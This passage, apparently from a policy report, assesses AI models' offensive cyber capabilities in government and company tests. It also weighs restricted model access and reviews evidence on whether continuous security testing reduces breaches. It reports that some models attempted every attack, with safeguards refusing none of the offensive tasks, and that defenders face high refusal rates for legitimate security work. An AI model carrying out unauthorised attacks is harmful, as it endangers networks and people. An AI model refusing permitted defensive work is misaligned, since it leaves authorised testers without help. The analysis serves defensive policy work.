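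The range made the attack easier, since it contained a planted path and had no defenders. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved none of the company's hardest challenges. Completing The Last Ones therefore mainly suggests a risk to small networks with known weaknesses. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in AISI and CAISI's tests. Its size is more of an obstacle, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters won't run on an ordinary computer, though criminals can rent or steal access to larger ones.

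Newer open-weight models are already stronger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US models. AISI had estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months for the previous generation and 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' ability to carry out attacks during 2027.

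This gap gives defenders time to act if they can use the strongest models first. An owner who finds a weakness on the day a new model comes out will finish well before an equally capable open-weight model appears if the repair takes 43 days, but not if it waits 31 weeks in a queue, as repairs do at the company in the backlog example. The gap also does not protect against a government that has its own models or someone who gets past the safeguards on a closed one.

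Open-weight models help defenders too. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai, using Z.ai's models, won a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations.

### Restricted access to the strongest models

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their strongest models for attacks. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting weaknesses, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave vetted security partners only two weeks to evaluate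 GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights to everyone.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra reached this level in testing, and OpenAI published an account of its preparations before releasing the model.

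The restrictions also affect legitimate testers, because models have trouble telling an authorised attack from a criminal one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates. In August 2026, OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that permits more security work.

A refusal halfway through a test is more dangerous than an obvious refusal at the start, as happened with two of the agents in the ARTEMIS trial, because a report that lists only successful attacks makes it look like a clean result. If the model refused to continue in 12 of 30 runs, only 18 runs were clean, and the upper limit on the success rate is 15% instead of 10%. The testing platform should therefore report refusals separately.

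Restrictions probably help defenders overall if vetting is quick and includes smaller organisations. They can delay criminals by months, long enough for many repairs. But the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain the most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind. A small hospital that can't get access to the best models, or can't afford the repairs, may get little from the delay.

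### Whether continuous testing reduces breaches

Continuous testing should prevent some breaches by leading owners to repair weaknesses sooner. However, no independent study appears to have compared breaches at organisations that test continuously with breaches at similar ones that don't.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* provides the best indirect evidence. It reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, of how security measures relate to real incidents. The strongest predictor of incidents was the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, followed by the speed of installing updates. One insurer found that customers with an unresolved critical weakness were 33% more likely to make a claim.

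Continuous testing can show which exposed systems an attacker could use and which updates are urgent. But these studies measured exposure and updates, so they don't show how much benefit testing adds. An owner who closed unnecessary connections and installed updates promptly would get much of the same benefit without simulating attacks.

In these studies, the effect of a security measure is also hard to separate from other differences between organisations. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Another study found that organisations with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted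 files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in general. The same may be true of companies that pay for continuous testing.

Marsh, an insurance broker and consultancy, has compared its customers' answers about security with their insurance claims. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly held discussion exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the research also linked red-team tests and penetration testing to better outcomes. The research didn't isolate continuous testing and relied on customers' descriptions of their own security.

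Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that organisations that automatically applied baseline security settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, which is some evidence for enforcing a baseline. The true effect is probably smaller, because Marsh examined each measure separately, so the figure also reflects other things those organisations did well.

Vendors offer weaker evidence. AttackIQ's *Leading Biosciences Company Demonstrates Security Control Effectiveness and Reduces Insurance Premiums* describes one customer that used simulated attacks to satisfy its insurer. A lower premium isn't proof of fewer breaches, and AttackIQ didn't compare the customer with a similar company. To support its claim that continuous testing makes incidents less likely, Cobalt describes an imagined company that finds a cloud storage mistake in time.

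Counting repaired weaknesses doesn't measure how much harm the tests prevented. Attackers never use most known vulnerabilities, so most of the repairs that followed the UK pilots may have prevented no breach, though one or two may have prevented a disaster.

A randomised trial would give a much clearer answer, but it would have to be large because serious breaches are rare. If 5% of organisations have a serious breach each year and continuous testing prevents a third of these breaches, a one-year trial comparing organisations with and without continuous testing would need about 2,250 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurers are well placed to run such a trial because they have thousands of customers and already record those customers' losses. An insurer could offer free testing to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims a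 year later.
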